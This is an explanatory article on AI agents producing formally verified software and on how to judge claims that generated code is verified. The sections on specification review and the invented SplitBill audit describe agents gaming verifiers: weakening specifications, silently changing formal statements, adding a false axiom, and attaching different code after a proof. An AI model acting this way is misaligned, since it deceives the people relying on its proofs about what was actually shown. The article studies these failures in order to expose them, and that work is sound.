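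Large sets of specifications can also contradict one another. The certificate validator decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text in which "=" marks padding at the end. One specification required the decoder to recognise "=" as padding, but another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Human reviewers had missed the conflict, which GPT-5.5 found by proving that no program could meet both requirements. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 faulty specifications in this way, most of which had a mistranslated definition or lacked a necessary condition.

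### Verified compilers

A compiler is a good test for agents because its correctness theorem is short, but the proof has to cover every program it might compile. In the Basis project, four agents spent 14 days writing a verified compiler in 93,000 lines of Lean. The compiler worked, but the proofs were unfinished. The agents could get the code working by running it on examples, but the proof needed an argument for each stage. If a team changes the language that connects two stages, it may have to repair the proofs of both.

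Agents have finished proofs for other compilers, usually with a smaller target or more guidance. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten agents that built a small programming language in a weekend, with five optimisations and a complete proof for each. De Moura wrote none of the about 7,400 lines of Lean, but when an agent got stuck, he told it to read the documentation.

Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler for Rocq. Human experts had spent several months proving a closely related stage correct, and Claude adapted their proof. The new proof has about 6,000 lines and took 94.5 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided the agent but wrote none of the proof.

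According to Rinard (2026), Claude Code wrote all of the Axon compiler's code and proofs in Lean, and the finished proofs guarantee that the compiler generates correct code. Rinard combined verification with testing, audits and *translation validation*, which checks the result of each compilation separately and can reduce how much of the compiler's code needs a general proof.

Slides from Lean describe a similar division of labour in verifying the borrow checker for Move, a language for smart contracts. (A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use or change a piece of data.) Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified it with Claude in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months. The work came to 39,000 lines. Claude repaired broken proofs, extended established patterns to new cases and handled routine arguments, but new proof strategies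 still needed human insight. For example, reasoning about calls from one function to another took two days.

The Basis result is therefore weak evidence that agents cannot produce a verified compiler. It is stronger evidence that agents without a strategy for connecting the pieces can write a lot of Lean in two weeks and still not prove the theorem.

### A complete kernel with concurrency

The strongest evidence that agents can help verify a whole system comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system that was not designed for verification. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Unlike the verified version of seL4, it runs on several processor cores at once and accepts interrupts while kernel code is running.

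The main theorem describes what a user can see. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a short list of error messages. To prove this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to show that the kernel starts correctly, manages memory, reads the disk, and recovers no matter when the power fails. The theorem covers eight cores and every order in which their memory accesses can interleave.

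Listing those orders would be impractical, so the proof uses *concurrent separation logic*, in which each part of the proof owns a part of the system's state that nothing else may change. A thread owns the data a lock protects for as long as it holds the lock. A proof about one function then doesn't have to account for what other threads do to the rest of the state.

The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the framework, and produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code, compared with about 23 for seL4. The comparison is rough because the xv6 proof covers the compiled machine code, includes much more detail about the hardware, and also covers several user programs. Because the proof is about machine code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The verification uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the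 kernel.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich, both experts in operating systems, designed the overall approach and played a large part in choosing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

The theorem also leaves out some important properties. It limits what the system may print but does not guarantee that it will print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Running the real system shows that it does produce output. The theorem also does not rule out secret data leaking from one program to another.

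Even so, the xv6 verification suggests that agents failed in *Vero* partly because they lacked a plan, which people can still supply. Agents in *Vero* had 90 minutes and no human help, while those that verified xv6 had an expert design and more than three months. xv6 is harder in some ways than anything in *Vero*, which contains almost no concurrent protocols because they are difficult to translate into Lean projects of a moderate size.

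### One property across 123 libraries

Agents have covered far more code by proving much less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs.

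Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has one or more *fuzz targets*, small programs that take any sequence of bytes and pass it to the library. The project turned these tests into specifications. A fuzzer checks that a target does not crash on the inputs it tries, whereas Claude had to prove this for every input below a size limit.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple instruction set, and depend on a model of the processor and of Linux.

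The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 proof has about 183 lines per instruction. Different tools and authors could explain some of that gap, but a proof of good behaviour would probably be longer than a proof that nothing crashes.

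Trying to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what is apparently the first published proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library inside it. The proof shows that the restriction to RISC-V is not fundamental, but because it covers only one program, it does not show that the method already works on x86 at the same scale.

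### Shallow properties and full correctness

A *shallow* property is one that people can state once and apply to many programs. For example, "the program does not crash" means the same for an XML parser as for an image decoder. *Full functional correctness* means that the program gives a right answer for every allowed input, and what counts as right differs for each part of a system. The word "shallow" describes only the statement of a property, and its proof may still be extremely long.

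A library can satisfy a shallow property and still be useless, like the memory-safe queue that discards every item. To rule out an XML reader that silently drops data, someone has to write a specification of XML. *Vero* gives an idea of the work involved. Its 743 interfaces have 2,705 specifications, and people had to review them all. Anthropic's project also included a full correctness proof for one component, the Linux kernel's zlib code, showing that it follows RFC 1950, the standard for its data format. That proof needed its own specification, which would be no use for libexpat.

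Some strong properties can also be stated once. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean, and each translated statement had to mean the same as the original. With one definition of "the same" for the whole task, people spent about two days on work that would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Compilers benefit similarly because one theorem covers every program they compile. But the method carries over any mistakes in the original, and it needs an original to compare against.

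Even a theorem that people can state once may depend on a large specification. In *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, the investment firm Paradigm says it wants a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for smart contracts. Solidity has no formal definition apart from its existing compiler, so Paradigm wrote one in Lean. The firm expects its definition to contain many undetected differences from the real language and awards points to people who find them.

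Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. The no-crash proofs fit this argument. Their specifications already existed in another form, so agents could extend the work to 123 libraries by writing more proofs. Making proofs easier to produce helps less when every part needs a new specification.

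Verifying full applications will demand more of specifications. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, mentions Signal Shot, a project to verify the messaging app Signal from end to end. Google DeepMind has also announced verification work on Signal, along with a system called AlphaProof Code. A messaging app needs separate specifications for encryption, storage, group membership and much else, so verifying one is a much better test of full correctness than proving the same no-crash property for another hundred libraries.

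### Choosing what to verify

Few teams can specify everything, so they must choose which parts to verify. The best candidates have short, exact specifications and would cause serious harm if they failed. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, chose the mechanism that checks whether accounts have enough money in reserve. It set out to prove one property, fee solvency, which means that accounts can pay the fees for their transactions. The team began the proof when the mechanism was only a written proposal, and found the first bug within weeks, before anyone had implemented the mechanism. Because the proof was about a model of the mechanism, the team later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to that model.

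Which property to verify depends partly on which specifications already exist. For code that reads untrusted files or network traffic, a no-crash property is a sensible start, because crashes and memory errors there are often security holes and a fuzz target may already express the property. A round-trip property takes little more work to state. Full correctness makes sense for a small core whose results everything else relies on, such as the code that decides who may read a file.

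Verifying a checker is sometimes easier than verifying the program it checks. A delivery company could use an unverified program to plan its routes and a small verified one to confirm that every parcel is on exactly one van and no van is overloaded. A bug in the planner could still result in poor routes or none, but the checker would reject any plan that broke those rules. Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers.

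The boundary between verified and unverified code also needs care, because a proof may rely on preconditions that the unverified code violates. The safest approach is for the proof to assume nothing about the code on the other side. The xv6 proof allows user programs to do anything and shows that they still cannot corrupt the kernel's memory. Where such a proof is too difficult, the verified code can check its preconditions at runtime and return an error if they fail. In lean-zip, the file that caused the crash reached the unverified ZIP reader before any verified code, so a team drawing a boundary should trace where outside data enters the system and put the verified code, or at least a check, at that point.

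It seems better to verify parts that seldom change, since repairing the seL4 proof took a person-year. Agents make such repairs less work for people, and Claude did much of the repair work on the Move borrow checker. But if a change alters what the system is supposed to do, someone has to revise the specification before an agent can repair the proof.

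## Judging a claim that generated code is verified

The word "verified" may describe a kernel with a proof of what its users can see, or a program that a verifier accepted without checking its output. Someone who receives a "verified" program can find out which by asking six questions.

| Question | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| What did the verifier prove? | A missing or weak postcondition |
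| Is the theorem about the code that runs? | A model that differs from the program |
| Which inputs and machines does it cover? | Ordinary uses that fall outside the theorem |
| Which axioms and skipped proofs does it rely on? | Claims that nobody proved |
| Who wrote and reviewed the specification? | A misread or weakened requirement |
| What have independent tests found? | Bugs in the unverified parts and in the tools |

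### What the verifier proved

Dafny checks some properties of every program, such as that its loops end and that it never reads past the end of an array. A program with no postcondition can therefore pass verification without any proof that its answers are right.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens. They reproduced a 2025 method by Yue Li and two co-authors, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler converts it to Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they made ten attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that wasn't linked to a separately written specification, and only 1.9% had one that was. On two other sets of Python problems, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had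 a postcondition linked to a separate specification.

Most of the HumanEval programs were probably right, but the evidence for that came from the basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, and not from the proofs.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline, VCG, that rejects a program unless at least one postcondition uses a condition defined in the separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another.

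The paper illustrates both problems with a function that should return the maximum of a list. Suppose the specification defines a condition called `MaxCorrect` properly, but the function has no postcondition. Dafny accepts the function without ever using the definition. VCG would reject that program, but it would accept one like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
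}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, this function returns 0. The postcondition refers to the specification, as VCG requires, but `MaxCorrect` allows any non-negative number. Evaluating `MaxCorrect` on a wrong output, such as 0 for this list, would expose the fault.

A specification can be faulty even when the code is correct. Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 VCG programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, then checked their preconditions against references and ran their postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs. The specifications of only 535 programs (40.7%) passed both checks.

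The missing ties in the Python programs do not prove that their postconditions were empty. A function that returns the larger of two integers could state its two conditions directly after `ensures` and fail VCG's check, even though its specification is faithful. A named condition that is always true would pass. Li and co-authors also did not design their method to supply postconditions. Their example prompt lists expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and the program checks when it runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting only the verifier's acceptance rate, not the method. They also caution that some hidden-test failures may come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests, and that they used only one model.

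### Whether the theorem is about the code that runs

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. According to Tolmach and Klaus, this led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, some of which depended on the timing of parallel steps. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it does not prove the code correct. The Lean version is Claude's interpretation of the original. It might omit what happens after an error, for instance, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

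Anyone who proves a theorem about a model of a program therefore has to connect the model to the program. One way is to use a translator with fixed rules, like the one in Aeneas. Fixing a bug in a rule corrects every program that uses it, whereas a language model's mistakes have to be corrected one by one. Another way is to prove that the model and the program are equivalent, as Category Labs did for its C++ function. *Differential fuzzing* takes less work. It runs the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. It can miss differences, but it will usually catch a crude mistranslation.

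If the claimant offers no such connection, the theorem is only about a design. The theorem can still be valuable for a concurrent protocol, where Tolmach and Klaus think a deliberately abstract model may be the right thing to study.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything a proof relies on without proving. For a proof about source code, it usually includes the specification, the verifier, the formal definition of the programming language, the compiler, any unverified libraries, the operating system and the hardware. The no-crash proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries have a different trusted base, because they are about compiled programs.

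Proving a theorem about the compiled binary removes the compiler and the definition of the source language from the trusted base. If the compiler introduced a bug that could cause a crash, the proof would fail. Keles adds that programs in many languages compile to the same machine instructions, so one model of the machine can replace a separate definition of each language. But the theorem applies only to the binary it was proved for. Recompiling the library with different settings produces another binary, which the old proof does not cover.

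The machine model formally describes what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. If the description of an instruction is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real processor. However, people can reuse the same model in later proofs, so it is worth checking thoroughly.

The operating-system model describes how Linux starts a program, gives it memory, supplies its input and ends it, so the proof can cover a complete run of the program without including Linux's source code. But nobody has proved that the real Linux kernel behaves as the model does, so the reader has to trust that too. Keles thinks the combined trusted base is still huge.

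Leip lists the assumptions behind a proof of the same kind for an x86 program. The processor must match the one in the team's test machine, the kernel must never refuse certain requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during startup, before it reaches the programmer's own code.

The assumption about the processor matters because glibc, the standard C library on most Linux computers, contains several versions of some routines and picks one to suit the processor. On a different x86 processor, it might pick a routine that the proof does not cover. For the processor in the proof, glibc's routine for comparing two strings has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. The equivalent in musl, a simpler library, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps when compiled for RISC-V.

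The no-crash proofs used musl and RISC-V, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage Leip quotes. The theorems therefore don't cover the copy of libexpat on an ordinary laptop. They are still good evidence about it, because it and the verified copy come from largely the same C code, and a bug in that code would usually affect both.

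The bounds on inputs are easier to check. A developer has no guarantee when calling a library function that none of the 239 entry points reaches, or when passing the library a 100 MB file.

### Axioms and skipped proofs

Proof tools let people mark a statement as true without proving it, which is useful while work is unfinished. In Lean, the placeholder for a missing proof is `sorry`. A proof that still contains a placeholder can look complete in a summary, so a reader should ask for a list of everything the theorem assumes.

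Lean can produce this list automatically. Anthropic reports that Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, so Claude had not proved something easier under the same name.

In libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, skipped proofs hid errors in the specification itself. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three errors in the formal work on ML-KEM, a US encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. One concerns a step that turns a *d*-bit number *x* back into a larger one by rounding 3329*x*/2*ᵈ* to the nearest integer. To round this way, one adds half the divisor, here 2*ᵈ*⁻¹, before dividing and discarding the remainder. The specification instead adds 1,664, which is the right number for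 a neighbouring formula that divides by 3,329. When *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the specification gives 1664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

The Rust code uses the right formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the error, but the build settings skipped it.

Another error was a lemma stating that certain numbers fit in a single bit, although they range from 0 to 4,095. A developer introduced it in March 2025, in a change meant to remove skipped proofs. By default, the build system accepted slow proofs like this one without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automatic build that turned the checks on. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

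Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, so its account of Cryspen's motives calls for caution, but anyone can check the errors in the published code. Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, shortly before the three errors became public. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, that only part of the library was verified, and that the repository documented which parts were. By Symbolic Software's account, the Rust code was right in the two cases where the specification was wrong, so the errors do not clearly refute his claim about the code. They do undermine his claim about the documentation, because a module with skipped proofs is not fully verified.

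Published logs from a clean build with every proof switched on would settle most questions of this kind.

### Who wrote and reviewed the specification

An agent rewarded for passing the verifier may weaken the statement or assume the difficult part. A similar change can happen during translation into formal language. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. Researchers gave a model the deliberately false reasoning that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's Lean version required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion became provable. All the specially trained models in the study made silent changes of this kind, and the models best at formalising true statements made the most.

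People have similar incentives. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that a company whose code fails a proof shortly before a release may weaken the specification until the code passes. The change is hard to detect because it looks like an engineering decision. The article recommends treating every change to a specification as relevant to security and reviewing it as carefully as a change to the code.

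Ye and colleagues used several audits to catch agents that cheat. They copied only the parts an agent was allowed to write into a fresh copy of the project, which undid any edits to the specification. They rejected proofs that relied on axioms outside an approved list. They also used automatic rules and a language model to look for subtler tricks, such as attaching different code to a function after proving things about it. These audits compare the finished work with the specification the agent received, so they cannot detect a specification that was too weak from the start.

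Agents do not always cheat. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalise about 30 pages of cryptographic arguments at the company Succinct. The team never caught Claude adding axioms. When a mistake in the definitions made a theorem weaker than intended, Claude still proved the stronger version internally.

But Claude's definitions contained mistakes that were easy to miss. It sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is like confusing "every lock has a key that opens it" with "one key opens every lock". It also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which made the protocol easier to prove secure. Most of the human work went into reviewing statements and definitions over dozens of rounds. The team found most of the mistakes only after building a page showing the English and the Lean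 side by side. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions themselves and use the model only for proofs.

Anyone who claims that generated code is verified should be able to name a person who read the specification and explain how it was tested. If one model wrote the specification, the code and the proof, and nobody reviewed the specification, the proof shows only that the model's code matches its own specification.

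### What independent tests find

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
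| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |

Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about the connecting code. Verdi's servers, for example, relied on one read from the network returning a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it had arrived. A client could also hide a second command inside the name of a key, which made the server answer later requests incorrectly.

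Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent messages in a way that can duplicate them. Suppose Alice stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network delivers Alice's original message again, the server puts "NA" back. Carol can then read Bob's reply but not the request that prompted it, which Chapar was supposed to prevent.

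Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs. An ordinary interruption of the verifier was enough to trigger one of these bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they searched specifically for them for more than eight months. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs. Most of the 16 faults they did find were in components of a few hundred lines, so they built a testing tool for those components that could detect 13 of the 16.

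Recent cases mostly show the same pattern. In a test of lean-zip described on kirancodes.me, the theorems and documentation were removed first so that the agent wouldn't give up early on learning that the code was verified. The more serious of the two bugs it found, the overflow in Lean's runtime, was again outside the verified code. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more.

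HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped develop, has been in use for nine years, including in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in its unverified C code, which is only about 1,800 lines, compared with 245,000 lines of verified source.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi also examined verified cryptography from Amazon and found the same types of failure, though the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented and managed those failures.

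These results suggest testing the boundary of the verified code first, with malformed files, partial messages, full disks and unusual machines. Ordinary tests of the verified part are also worthwhile. If a program fails in a way that its theorem seems to rule out, the specification is weaker than it looks, an assumption is false, or one of the tools has a bug.

### Whether to keep the phrase "formally verified software"

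Keles wants people to state which properties they proved, what they assumed and what they left out, instead of calling the code verified. One reason is that a proof covers every case, so a single mistake in a definition or model can invalidate it, whereas a bug report concerns one case that anyone can reproduce. Keles is confident in bug reports but not in claims that a system is verified.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is more enthusiastic. He writes that he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof. But the checker does not catch a nonsensical specification, which is what concerns Keles.

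Verification claims with clear limits already improve on testing. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, and interprets this as a sign that the existing tests were effective. It describes the main benefit as a guarantee that, for each verified function, the targeted kinds of error cannot occur on any input within the proof's limits. The project also found incorrect results in some processor-specific code and mistakes in the documentation, partly because people had to state the safety requirements precisely when writing specifications.

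A proof increases confidence only in the property its theorem states. One test on the list 5, 3, 7 reveals more about the function that always returns 0 than its proof does. A program can also be proved to match a specification that contains a bad design decision. For example, if the specification treats every computer on an office network as trustworthy, a verified program may carry out commands from an infected printer. *After Cheap Discovery* notes that writing a specification at least forces people to decide early whom the program should trust.

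Keles is right about the phrase, because it covers both HACL* and a Dafny program with no postcondition. The remedy is to state the limits of each proof, but a reader who dismisses proofs because they have limits gives up better evidence than tests can supply. A theorem that a parser binary won't crash on files under 64 MB is more useful than years of fuzzing to someone who runs that binary on such files. It is much less useful to someone who needs the parser to return the right data.

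### Auditing an invented claim

Suppose a company announces, "SplitBill, our app for sharing a restaurant bill, is formally verified. An AI agent wrote the code and 41 theorems, and Lean accepts all of them."

The number of theorems doesn't help a customer judge the claim, so the customer starts by reading the main one. For a program that splits a restaurant bill, it states that the diners' shares add up to the bill. If three diners split a bill of 1,000 cents, the theorem allows shares of 334, 333 and 333, but it also allows one diner to pay everything. The specification needs another condition, such as a requirement that no two shares differ by more than a cent.

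The theorem is about a Lean function, while the app runs JavaScript that the agent wrote separately. Nobody has compared the two. The theorem also requires at least one diner, but the app lets a user remove everyone from the table, and the company has not checked what happens then.

Next, the customer has Lean list the axioms behind the theorem. The list includes the standard ones and one that the agent added: for every bill *b* and number of diners *n*, *n* × (*b* ÷ *n*) = *b*. This would be true of fractions, but the function divides whole numbers of cents and rounds down. When three diners split 1,000 cents, *b* ÷ *n* is 333, so the axiom implies that 999 = 1,000, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. The function charges each diner *b* ÷ *n*, which leaves this bill one cent short, and Lean accepts the theorem only because of the false axiom.

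The company says that the agent wrote the specification from a one-line request and that no employee read it. A reader who had split a bill with friends would probably have noticed that it allowed one diner to pay for everyone. A single test with 1,000 cents and three diners would also have exposed the false axiom, because the result contradicts the theorem.

The company can fix all this in an afternoon. It adds the fairness condition, removes the axiom, has the agent distribute the leftover cents, and makes the app reject a bill with no diners. It can then publish a claim customers can use: "For every bill in whole cents and every group of at least one diner, the Lean version of SplitBill returns shares that add up to the bill and differ by at most one cent. The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and two employees reviewed the specification. The JavaScript version gave the same answers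 on a million random bills, but we have not proved that it always will."
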